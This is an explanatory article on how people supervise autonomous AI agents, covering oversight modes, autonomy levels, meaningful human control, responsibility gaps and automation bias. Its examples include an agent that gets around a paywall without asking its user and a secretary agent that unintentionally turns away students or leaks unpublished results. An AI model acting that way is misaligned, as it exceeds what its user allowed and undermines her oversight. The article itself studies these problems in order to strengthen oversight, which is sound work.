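# Human supervision of autonomous AI systems and the division of regulatory responsibility

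## What does it mean to supervise an AI system that acts on its own?

Human oversight means people monitoring, correcting, overriding or stopping an AI system. It is among the most common safeguards in AI policy. The European Union's AI Act requires it for systems it classifies as high-risk, and companies that sell AI products routinely tell customers to check the output. The idea developed around software that gives one answer at a time, but AI agents use tools to carry out long sequences of actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. An agent's autonomy is the extent to which it chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding each one.

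### One task, two systems

The head of a research group, for example, gets email from collaborators, students, journalists and administrators, and some of what she knows is confidential. If her software only recommends replies, she opens a message, reads the proposed reply, and sends, rewrites or deletes it. No reply goes out unless she sends it. She judges one reply at a time, with the original message in front of her.

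*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses a "secretary agent" as its running example. The agent sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, turns down low-priority requests and passes awkward cases to the user, handling dozens of items an hour. If the user checks every step, she gains nothing by delegating. Steps that look harmless individually can also do damage together. If she reviews only the overall pattern once a week, she may find out on Friday that the agent turned away a student in trouble on Monday.

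*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the same change more generally. People who oversaw older systems checked a single prediction or risk score. Someone overseeing an agent has to check plans, tool calls and intermediate results that arrive faster than anyone can properly review them. The overseer is usually also the user, who has her own work to finish and turned to the agent to save time.

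### When does the person act?

Newcomers can understand supervision more easily by asking when the person acts than by relying on the usual terms, human "in the loop" and human "on the loop," which are a poor guide.

A human in the loop reviews each action before it takes effect. For example, the secretary agent writes a reply and waits for the group leader to approve it. A human on the loop supervises during the work or after it. The agent sends replies by itself while the group leader watches and can stop it, or she reads the log later and changes its settings. In anticipatory oversight, she decides before the agent starts whom it may answer, what it must never disclose and when it must refer a message to her.

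When she goes to lunch, the mail stops if she is in the loop but keeps going out if she is on the loop. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, explain the difference causally. The person in the loop is a "gate", because the process yields no output without their contribution, and the person on the loop is a "switch", because they can redirect a process that runs anyway. Baum and Laux point to a well-known scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto it. The scale treats this as one more increment, but if the human doesn't respond, the computer does nothing at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6.

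If the agent's replies have already gone out when the group leader reads the log on Friday, her review can only improve next week's replies. She can still act in time, however long the wait, if the agent holds the whole batch until Friday and lets her remove messages before it sends them.

One person can occupy all these positions at once, as Baum and Laux show with a self-driving car. The driver must confirm each lane change, so she is in the loop for that task. The car picks its own route unless she overrides it, so she is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for her to correct, but she may be able to set its sensitivity beforehand, a form of anticipatory oversight.

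Authors use the "loop" terms differently. Baum and Laux count anticipatory oversight as a variety of "on the loop", because the person shapes a process that would run without her. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, and it describes the drawbacks of each approach. Approving every decision gives the most control but is the slowest, and when there are many decisions, people start approving them without proper checks. Monitoring keeps the process quick but depends on vigilance, which fades. A supervisor over the loop can handle large numbers but notices harm to an individual late. In practice, people combine these approaches. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers set limits beforehand, planned jointly with the agent, watched it work and reviewed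 the result.

None of these labels guarantees that anybody is supervising. Someone who clicks "approve" on everything without thinking is in the loop, but Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for someone who has the preparation and the position to monitor the system and step in.

### Sheridan's five functions

Engineers met a version of this problem decades ago, in aircraft, power stations and industrial robots. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the standard account of it under the name supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) describes a person who sets the starting conditions for a computer, adjusts it from time to time and receives information from it, while the computer runs the process through its own sensors and machinery. The name comes from an analogy with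 managing staff, where a supervisor gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary.

The supervisor's work is a cycle of five functions:

- Plan: decide what the computer should do automatically, and when to shut it down.
- Teach: put the plan into a form the computer can execute (the 1984 report has "instruct").
- Monitor: watch the automatic operation and make small adjustments.
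- Intervene: break in to stop a task, start another or take over by hand.
- Learn: draw on the experience to plan better next time.

Adjustments during monitoring happen within very short intervals, an intervention leads to new instructions after a longer delay, and lessons reach the planning stage more slowly still. Supervision need not be divided into exactly five functions. Sheridan, in *Automation*, lists six, with the diagnosis of problems as a separate step before intervention.

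Growing autonomy weakens monitoring the most. Sheridan and Hennessy already noted that a supervisor cannot be aware of everything happening in a complex, semi-autonomous system. Baum and colleagues argue that this difficulty is inherent in AI agents, because watching and correcting individual steps more closely reduces the autonomy that was the reason for using an agent. Intervention also gets harder, since a supervisor cannot step in on a problem she has not noticed. Supervision therefore depends more on planning and teaching beforehand and on learning afterwards.

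There is some evidence that working practice has moved this way. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced programmers use AI coding agents on their own tasks for about 40 minutes, then asked them to draw how they supervised. The resulting cycle differed from Sheridan's. Planning included the first round of teaching, because a plan in ordinary language was already an instruction the agent could follow. Monitoring alternated with a stage the programmers called waiting, in which they set another agent to work or did something unrelated, such as watching YouTube. Checking the finished work had become a separate stage. Learning often meant updating guidance files for the agent to read next time.

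The researchers had shown Sheridan's framework to the participants before they drew anything, so agreement with it is weak evidence, and departures from it are more informative. Park and colleagues also studied online discussions among developers, and in their first 30 threads they marked 1,114 passages about supervision. Of these, 366 concerned review of completed work and only 73 concerned monitoring. The researchers had picked threads with a lot of such material, and what developers write about may not reflect how they spend their time.

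### How much autonomy, and who sets it?

Sheridan's functions describe the supervisor's work but not how much of it a given agent leaves to the user. Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose a scale for that in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, defining each level by the role the user plays.

| Level | User's role | Who plans | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | Run the whole task and call on the agent for help |
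| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Edit the plan, divide the work, take over the agent's share |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, with the user's feedback | Comment, ask for changes, pause the agent |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | Supply passwords, resolve blockages, sign off consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | The agent | Read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch |

The paper follows one request, for a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States, through all five levels. The agent's handling of locked sources differs by level. At level 2, it tells the user that it cannot get past a paywall, and she decides whether the article matters. At level 4, it asks her for a login and otherwise skips what it cannot open. At level 5, it finds a way around the obstacle without asking her. A level describes the whole arrangement, so it can include several modes of involvement.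 At level 4, for example, the user states in advance which actions need her approval, which is anticipatory involvement, and is then in the loop only for those actions.

In this example, the model, tools and working environment stay the same from level 1 to level 5. This illustrates Feng, McDonald and Zhang's central claim that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on simple, well-defined jobs. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, meaning the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day without supervision.

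The claim that autonomy is separate from capability is right about design, and it matters for policy because it makes a high level of autonomy somebody's choice. The two are harder to separate in measurement. Their proposed test starts an agent with no help and adds user involvement until the agent reaches a required score. The level is the least involvement that suffices, which comes close to measuring how much the agent can manage alone, a kind of capability. The level also doesn't determine the risk. As they point out, an agent that can earn money after one click of approval is about as risky as one that needs no click. Mitchell and colleagues add that such scales leave out the mental effort each role demands. An approver may only have to press a button, but doing so responsibly requires judging each decision as an expert would and keeping the agent's whole plan in mind.

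### Oversight, control, responsibility and liability

People often use these four words as if they meant the same thing. Suppose the secretary agent sends unpublished results to a journalist.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate human work to reduce the risks of an AI system by monitoring it and intervening when necessary. Intervening requires both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to change it. A group leader who reads the system's log every evening is monitoring it, but too late to intervene before the day's results are released.

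*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The group leader wanted her results kept confidential but could not ensure this, so she had lost control on this point. On the paper's account, disruption is enough for a person to lose control, even if the agent gains none itself.

Responsibility concerns who must answer for what happened. Much of the philosophical work on it belongs to the theory of meaningful human control, which requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons (tracking) and that at least one person understand it well enough to answer for it (tracing). Baum and colleagues argue that whoever sets an agent to work owes an account of what it does, even without being at fault, because that person had the chance to take precautions. Gaube and colleagues warn that an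 organisation may instead make someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them any real means of doing so, which creates an illusion of human control.

A person or organisation is legally liable when the law makes them pay compensation or bear a penalty. Liability can fall on a company rather than on any individual, and under strict-liability rules it can arise even when nobody was careless. In the secretary case, those liable could include the provider, which developed and supplied the agent, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it in its own work. The group leader might owe nothing in law, even if she feels fully responsible. Her university might have to pay damages although none of its staff did anything blameworthy.

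### Who checks?

Liability usually applies after harm has occurred, but regulators are supposed to act earlier. Two common ways to regulate AI are through sectoral regulators and horizontal laws. A sectoral regulator is responsible for one field, such as medicines, finance or road safety, whatever technology people use in it. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, oversees medical devices, which include some diagnostic software. A horizontal law, such as the EU's AI Act, applies to AI across all fields. A sectoral regulator knows its field but may have no power over an agent that works outside it or across several fields. A horizontal law can close such gaps, but its rules must be general enough to fit both a hospital and a bank. The two can coexist, since a horizontal law needs authorities to enforce it, and a government may give that job to its existing sectoral regulators.

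Any agent therefore raises the questions of whether people can supervise it and which public authority checks that they do. A bad answer to either can undermine a good answer to the other. For example, a regulator may require a human overseer for work that no human could follow, or a company may develop a sound method of supervision that no authority has the power to inspect.

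## What makes human control meaningful?

A law can require a human overseer without giving her control of anything. She may approve each action of a system she does not understand, based on information she has no time to read. Philosophers have tried to say what separates her from someone who is really in charge. Their most developed answer is the theory of meaningful human control, whose name comes from an argument about weapons.

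### Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapon systems, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). By 2014 the phrase had become a central theme of United Nations talks on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves once launched.

For autonomous weapons, the principle of meaningful human control was that humans should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) connects this principle with three worries. First, robots might be unable to tell a civilian from a fighter, or to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Second, letting a machine decide who lives and who dies might be wrong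 however well it performed. Third, if a robot did something that would be a war crime for a soldier, there might be nobody to hold responsible.

The term "meaningful human control" appealed partly because the word "meaningful" draws attention to the quality of control, which the phrase "in the loop" does not specify. In 2015, the American defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre gave the example of an operator who is in the loop but decides nothing, because his whole job is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on.

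In 2004, Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for the problem of having nobody to answer for what a machine does. Ordinarily its maker or operator is responsible, because they can predict and control it. But a machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that neither of them could foresee, and it makes no sense to blame the machine itself. Matthias argued that society must either give up such machines or accept harm for which nobody is responsible.

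Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that armies should not send autonomous robots to war, because a just war requires that somebody can answer for the deaths in it. As Veluwenkamp (2022) summarises the argument in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Sparrow considered whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the robot itself could answer for an unlawful killing, and found none of them satisfactory.

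Meaningful human control offers a way to avoid this choice. If people can keep the right kind of control over an autonomous machine, they can go on using it and still be responsible for what it does. But for several years, neither lawmakers nor engineers had a detailed theory of what kind of control that was.

### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built their theory on the older question of when people control their own actions well enough to be responsible for them. Some philosophers think this requires a special human power to choose free of prior causes. If so, any decision passed to a machine would fall outside human responsibility. They therefore started from compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible even though their actions have ordinary causes. On this view, responsibility depends on the kind of process that leads to the action.

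They used the version that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. A person has what Fischer and Ravizza call guidance control over an action when the process that produces it meets two conditions:

- Responsiveness to reasons: in a wide enough range of situations, the process lets her recognise strong reasons for or against acting, and can lead her to act on them.
- Ownership: the process is her own, because she has taken responsibility for it. She sees that her choices affect the world and that others may praise or blame her for the effects, and she has good evidence for both beliefs.

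Someone with agoraphobia may see a stranger in trouble outside and fully recognise the reason to help, but the phobia keeps her indoors. Her decision process is not responsive enough to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons quite flexibly, but they are the reasons of whoever brainwashed him, so he lacks ownership of his decision process. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has no such excuse, because she chose the process knowing that it was random.

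The coin example also suggests how the theory extends to machines, because a decision process can include things outside a person's mind. When a commander uses an autonomous weapon, the process includes her orders, the software, the sensors and the people who built and maintain them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions to this whole chain. Responsiveness becomes the tracking condition and ownership becomes the tracing condition, and both are necessary for meaningful human control.

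### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition when its behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. Here, "responds" means that the behaviour would have been different if the reason had been different.

The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a viewer watches Federer win match point against Nadal at Wimbledon and concludes that Federer is this year's champion. But rain has interrupted play, and the BBC is showing last year's final between the same two players. Federer later wins this year's match too. The viewer's belief was true and he had good grounds for it, but it was not knowledge, because he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

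For a system that ought to do A for reason R, the same test has two parts:

- If R did not hold, the system would not do A.
- If R did hold, the system would do A across a suitable range of circumstances.

A system can have a good record so far and still rely on the wrong cues. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues described an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was relying on snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

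The secretary agent can fail in the same way. Suppose it withholds the group leader's manuscript from a journalist. If it does so because the results are confidential, it tracks the group leader's reason and would send the same file once a journal had published it. If it only blocks large attachments, it has kept the results confidential by luck and would let a short summary through.

Tracking requires a system to detect the relevant facts, such as whether there are children near a target, and to adjust its behaviour to the reasons people have in light of those facts. Tracking need not be perfect. Statistical systems can qualify, and the reliability they need depends on their use. For example, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect a robot in healthcare to respond better to signs of distress than a robot in a shop.

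Tracking also does not guarantee good behaviour. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway for military advantage. On this account, the weapon tracks her reasons even though they are bad. The attack is unlawful but under human control, and she is clearly responsible for it.

### Tracing

A drunk driver may be in no state to make a responsible decision at the moment he crashes. People blame him all the same, because he chose to drink when he knew that he would drive. Philosophers say that his responsibility traces back to that choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea from one person at two moments to many people and a machine. Among all those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, there must be at least one who:

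- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have; and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects.

The same person must both understand a weapon's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Programmers may know those limits well but assume that officers will decide how to use the weapon, while the officers accept that the decision is theirs but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, which creates a responsibility gap.

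Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous drone, including whether it can comply with the law in that battle, whether anyone could deactivate it immediately and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A general who orders its use without being able to judge these things does not satisfy the tracing condition, regardless of her legal responsibility.

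Tracing responsibility can also lead to someone other than the person at the controls. Collision-avoidance systems in aircraft steer two planes apart in a split second, and pilots defer to them by default. Van den Hoven has argued that before a flight, a pilot must check, or have others check, that the cockpit will let him do his duty. If he neglected this, he may be responsible for a later collision even though he could do nothing in the final seconds. If he relied in good faith on engineers or inspectors who did their work badly, they are responsible. Designers owe users a system they can check in this way.

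So the condition requires that somebody can foresee harm and has a reason to prevent it, not only that somebody can be blamed after an accident.

### Approval without control, control without approval

The man described earlier, who presses a button when a light comes on, could be confirming every strike that a targeting program proposes. His screen shows only a target number. He would press the button even if the target were a bus full of children, so his approval makes the weapon no more responsive to reasons. He knows that people will blame him for a mistake, but he cannot judge what the program is able to recognise. If the developers can judge this but regard the decision as his, nobody satisfies the tracing condition. The weapon is then outside meaningful human control, even though he approves every strike.

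A driverless shuttle in a small town can meet both conditions even if nobody approves its individual manoeuvres. Suppose the shuttle cannot cope safely with cyclists, so the town's engineers have given it a fenced lane of its own, much as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest for automated cars. Within the lane it keeps to the speed limit, follows the signals and stops for obstacles. The head of the transport department understands the shuttle's limits and knows that residents will rightly turn to her if it hurts someone.

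This is more contested for weapons. Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell hold that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda replies that commanders keep control if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, when deciding where and how to use the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can control a weapon's effects from a distance in time or space, but they doubt his assumption that existing procedures are enough, because commanders may not understand the weapons they deploy. They also judged that the robots of 2018, if allowed to start attacks on their own on a changing battlefield, would fail to track what the law of war requires.

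### Braking now and getting home safely

A driver may steer right because she wants, all at once, to leave the motorway, get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) places such reasons on a scale by how closely they influence what a system does. Proximal reasons are simple and close in time to the action, such as the intention to brake now. Distal reasons are more general and further off, such as the plan to get home safely. Social norms and traffic laws, which express other people's reasons, are further out still.

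Only relative distance matters on this scale. Someone on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars may wait about 14 minutes for it to react, but her intention to avoid a crater is still closer to the vehicle's behaviour than her plan for the day's exploration is.

The main example is a car that a person can either drive or leave to drive itself. In 2016 a Tesla Model S was on its "autopilot" setting, which required the driver to stay alert and ready to take over. The sensors missed a lorry crossing the road, the driver did not react, and he died in the collision.

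He had control of the car if we judge by proximal reasons alone. It would turn when he turned the wheel, and it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But a car with no automation also passes that test. He also had a distal reason, to arrive safely, and the car did not track it. It failed to detect the lorry. It also could not detect that he was not going to step in, so it did not do what he would then have wanted, such as slowing down and stopping in the emergency lane.

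Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more human intervention does not always mean more meaningful control. A car would need better automation than the Tesla had to carry out its driver's general plan as reliably as it obeys the steering wheel. This automation would put the car under more meaningful control if it made the car more responsive to human reasons, but not if it only made the car ignore its driver more often.

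The same distinction matters for AI agents. Baum and colleagues imagine the secretary agent declining meetings over a week, each for a sensible reason, such as a full slot or a minor topic. Students tend to ask at short notice, so they receive a disproportionate share of the refusals. The group leader is committed to mentoring her students and would reject this pattern if she saw it. But no single refusal reveals the pattern, so she might well have approved them all if asked about each one separately. Baum and colleagues therefore want her to state such commitments before the agent starts work.

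### Whose reasons count?

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketch a simple rule for conflicting reasons, in which the car responds to a proximal reason unless it conflicts with a more distal one. In their first example, Lucy is driving by hand through dense fog towards a wreck she cannot see, and her car swerves around it. She meant to drive straight on, but she also meant to get home safely, so the car followed the more general of her own reasons. In the second, John comes to the same wreck and wants to drive past, but his car disables the pedals, pulls over, calls the emergency services and tells him to get out and help.

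John's car responds to human reasons other than his own. It puts the public's rule about rescuing accident victims above his wish to go home, whereas a manufacturer worried about complaints might have preferred to leave him alone. The tracking condition refers to the "relevant" reasons of the "relevant" people without specifying either, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human. Designers and lawmakers can count as well as users, so a car may be under meaningful human control even if the person inside has no control over it.

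Veluwenkamp points out that the word "reason" is also ambiguous. It can mean a motivating reason, which moves somebody to act, or a normative reason, which is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes that it will rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. The intentions and plans on Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale are close to motivating reasons, which Veluwenkamp thinks is a mistake. Under theories of responsibility such as Fischer and Ravizza's, an addict is excused because, although she has plenty of motives, she cannot act on the good reasons she has to stop. If the appeal of meaningful human control comes from those theories, a system must track normative reasons.

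The choice determines whether the commander's unlawful weapon is under meaningful human control. The weapon tracks what motivates her, but not the facts that count against the attack. If tracking concerns normative reasons, the weapon is therefore outside meaningful human control, although she is just as responsible as before.

Veluwenkamp next argues that tracking cannot show who is responsible for a crash if all moral reasons are agent-neutral, as some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold. An agent-neutral reason for one person is equally a reason for everybody else. If braking would prevent an injury, the driver, the designer and the regulator all have the same reason to want the car to brake, so a car that tracks this reason is not tracking any particular person's reason. Yet some defenders of the tracking theory had expected tracking to show who is responsible.

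He sees three possible solutions. Defenders can deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would make their theory unacceptable to many moral philosophers. They can return to motivating reasons and find other support for the theory. Or they can use tracing instead of tracking to assign responsibility, which he considers the most plausible solution. This last solution also fits the case of the commander, whose responsibility rests on what she knew and chose.

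Baum and colleagues answer the objection differently, arguing that people have many of their reasons because of their roles. The group leader has to keep unpublished results confidential as a member of her university and make time for her students as their supervisor. Even if anyone could endorse the ultimate justification for these duties, they are her duties, so an agent that tracks them is tracking her reasons. This answer works for an agent with one identifiable user, and Baum and colleagues accept that it limits the theory to such cases. It helps less with John because his car responds to several parties, each with a legitimate role.

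The theory does not settle such disagreements. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio acknowledge this, noting that another rule could favour the driver's freedom and that reasonable people may differ about which is better. The theory does make the conflict visible, so that a legislature or a court can decide it openly, rather than an engineer deciding it for every driver by choosing a default setting.

### Is the idea too vague to use?

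According to Liu and Xu, meaningful human control still has no universally accepted definition, and the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous. The philosophical account removes some of this vagueness but adds its own, because it does not specify the range of circumstances in which a system must respond correctly or how well the responsible person must understand the system. An engineer cannot test for "relevant reasons", and a company could reasonably object to being fined for tracking them badly.

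Engineers may raise a more practical doubt, that recognising people's reasons and noticing when they conflict seems to require an understanding of meaning that machines may lack. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reply that the whole system has to respond to those reasons, including its human members and its surroundings, so not every part needs to understand them. For example, the fence along the shuttle's lane protects cyclists without any such understanding.

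The best reply to the charge of vagueness is that control comes in degrees and depends on the setting. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat tracking and tracing as criteria that a system can meet more or less fully, so a designer can compare two versions of a car even without a minimum score. The relevant reasons also differ between fields. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a car must follow traffic rules but need not comply with the laws of armed conflict. Specialists in each field have to fill in the details, as they already do when they define "safe" for lifts or medicines.

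That work is slow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied their account to weapons and then, as a first civilian example, to automated driving. Eight years later, Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, was still making the account usable for car designers.

The concept of meaningful human control is precise enough to rule out some arrangements, such as having a person only press a button, or splitting the necessary understanding of a weapon between its programmers and the officers who use it. It is much weaker as a standard for approval, because nobody can certify a system from the definition alone. If a legislature put the phrase into a statute without defining thresholds, courts and regulators would have to invent them.

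### Is the problem responsibility or control?

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, reject the debate's starting assumption that there are responsibility gaps. They define a responsibility gap as a situation in which an artificial agent does something for which blame is fitting, but no human deserves that blame. In their view, some apparent gaps are accidents for which there is no blame to assign. In other cases, philosophers have overlooked someone who is indirectly to blame, as a drunk driver is for a crash he could have prevented while still sober.

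Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say the problem is a lack of control. A control gap is the difference between the causal control an agent exercises and the moral control it ought to have, or at least imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A self-driving car has a great deal of causal control, since it can kill a pedestrian, but it cannot respond to moral considerations as a human driver can. This gap exposes other people to danger even if no accident ever happens. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks therefore propose a duty to close control gaps until the remaining risk is morally acceptable. Meaningful human control is one way to do this. The others are building machines that are moral agents in their own right, safety engineering and social control.

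This helps in practice because it directs attention to what designers and operators can do before anyone is hurt, and it gives them a goal, acceptable risk, that safety engineers already know how to work with. The change is smaller than it first appears, though, because the tracing condition also requires someone who can prevent harm. Baum and colleagues describe their aim as closing a control gap, but they still rely on both tracking and tracing.

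In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the older problem of responsibility gaps is real and can be solved, but not by a new law or technical tool alone. They argue that AI can create gaps in several forms of responsibility. These gaps have different causes and matter for different reasons, so an argument about blame may not apply to the other forms.

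Suppose the town's shuttle injures a child, although everybody had accepted the risk and nobody was careless. For Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, this is an accident and leaves no gap in responsibility. The parents may still feel that somebody owes them an answer. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* examines how victims can make sense of harm caused by an AI agent, and gives an important role to reactive attitudes, which are feelings such as resentment towards people who wrong us.

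If "responsibility" means deserving blame, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks have the stronger argument, because it is unfair to blame people who were not at fault, and an apparently blameless accident often results from an earlier careless decision. Baum and colleagues hold that whoever sets an agent to work has a duty to explain themselves to those affected. If responsibility includes that duty, even an acceptable risk can leave a responsibility gap when nobody takes the duty on.

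In 2022, Veluwenkamp also distinguished between whether anybody is responsible and whether anybody can find out who it is. His later paper, *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), proposes to replace the single idea of a responsibility gap with two: epistemic responsibility gaps, which concern knowledge, and control misalignments. Many people contribute to an AI system and its algorithms can be opaque, so an investigator may be unable to identify the person at fault even when there is one. Making the system safer reduces the number of such investigations but does not make them easier. For that, investigators need records of who decided what and what those people knew at the time.

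## Why are people poor at supervising reliable automation?

A person who understands a system when it is first deployed may be unable to correct it a year later. The tracing condition requires somebody who knows what the system can do, but that person also needs attention and skill when something goes wrong. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long argued that both decline when the machine rarely fails.

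### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic statement of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), by a psychologist at University College London. Lisanne Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial process plants. Designers there saw operators as unreliable and automated whatever they could. They left the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed. Her argument against this arrangement runs roughly as follows:

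1. People cannot keep watching effectively for something that almost never happens.
2. Someone who is not controlling a process lacks a detailed picture of its current state and needs time to build one.
3. Skills and knowledge fade when people do not use them.
4. The operator has to take over when something is already wrong, which demands more skill than normal running.
5. The owners installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, so he cannot check its decisions as it makes them.

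She concludes that automation gives the operator a task that only someone already controlling the process could do. Better automation makes this problem worse because failures become rarer and operators get less practice. The most successful systems may therefore need the most investment in operator training.

The fifth premise is the most open to challenge. It holds for decisions that a computer calculates from complete rules faster than anyone could follow. But some results are much easier to check than to produce, and a supervisor can judge those even if the machine is better at the task. The other four premises don't depend on this one. The argument also concerns the operator's job, not the safety of the whole plant. An automated plant with a poor supervisor may still have fewer accidents than one that people run by hand.

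### Watching for rare failures

Vigilance studies since Mackworth's in 1950 have found that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Bainbridge inferred that automatic alarms must do this monitoring. But somebody then has to notice when an alarm stops working, and operators pay little attention to equipment that has run well for a long time. Requiring them to keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

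Passive monitoring also weakens situation awareness, which means perceiving and understanding what is going on. Bainbridge described manual operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. They needed more than the current readings because they worked by predicting what the plant would do next. An operator who must suddenly respond to an alarm has had no such preparation and has to act on very little information.

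Automation can also hide faults. A controller may compensate for a growing fault until it no longer can, and by the time the operator sees a trend, the process may be beyond control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

The time available determines whether a human takeover is realistic. An operator who has several minutes can work out what is happening. If a fault in a nuclear reactor develops within seconds, the response must be automatic. Bainbridge said that nobody should build the plant if engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

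### Trusting a system that is usually right

Attentive supervisors can still make mistakes through automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article from July 2026, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots missed problems or followed faulty prompts. It puts the error rate at around 55% in scenarios where the pilots had the information to catch the mistake. The article doesn't identify the studies, so this figure is only a rough guide.

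*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
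|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The experiment shows that specialists are susceptible, but it does not show how often they make such errors at work, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real products and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The figures also compare bad advice with good advice, so they do not show how much worse bad advice is than no advice.

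*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) reports a radiography experiment that measured participants' accuracy before and after they saw an AI's feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points.

An AI system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and its designers had deliberately included many AI errors.

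People may defer in this way to any adviser. In another experiment, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and said it came from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### Skills that nobody practises

An experienced operator can bring an industrial process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge warned that an expert who has only monitored for a long time may perform like a beginner, and may then be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. She also reported a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned from manual control, which later generations would never acquire.

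Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a loss among 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths in the bowel during an examination, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

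The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, which may partly reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

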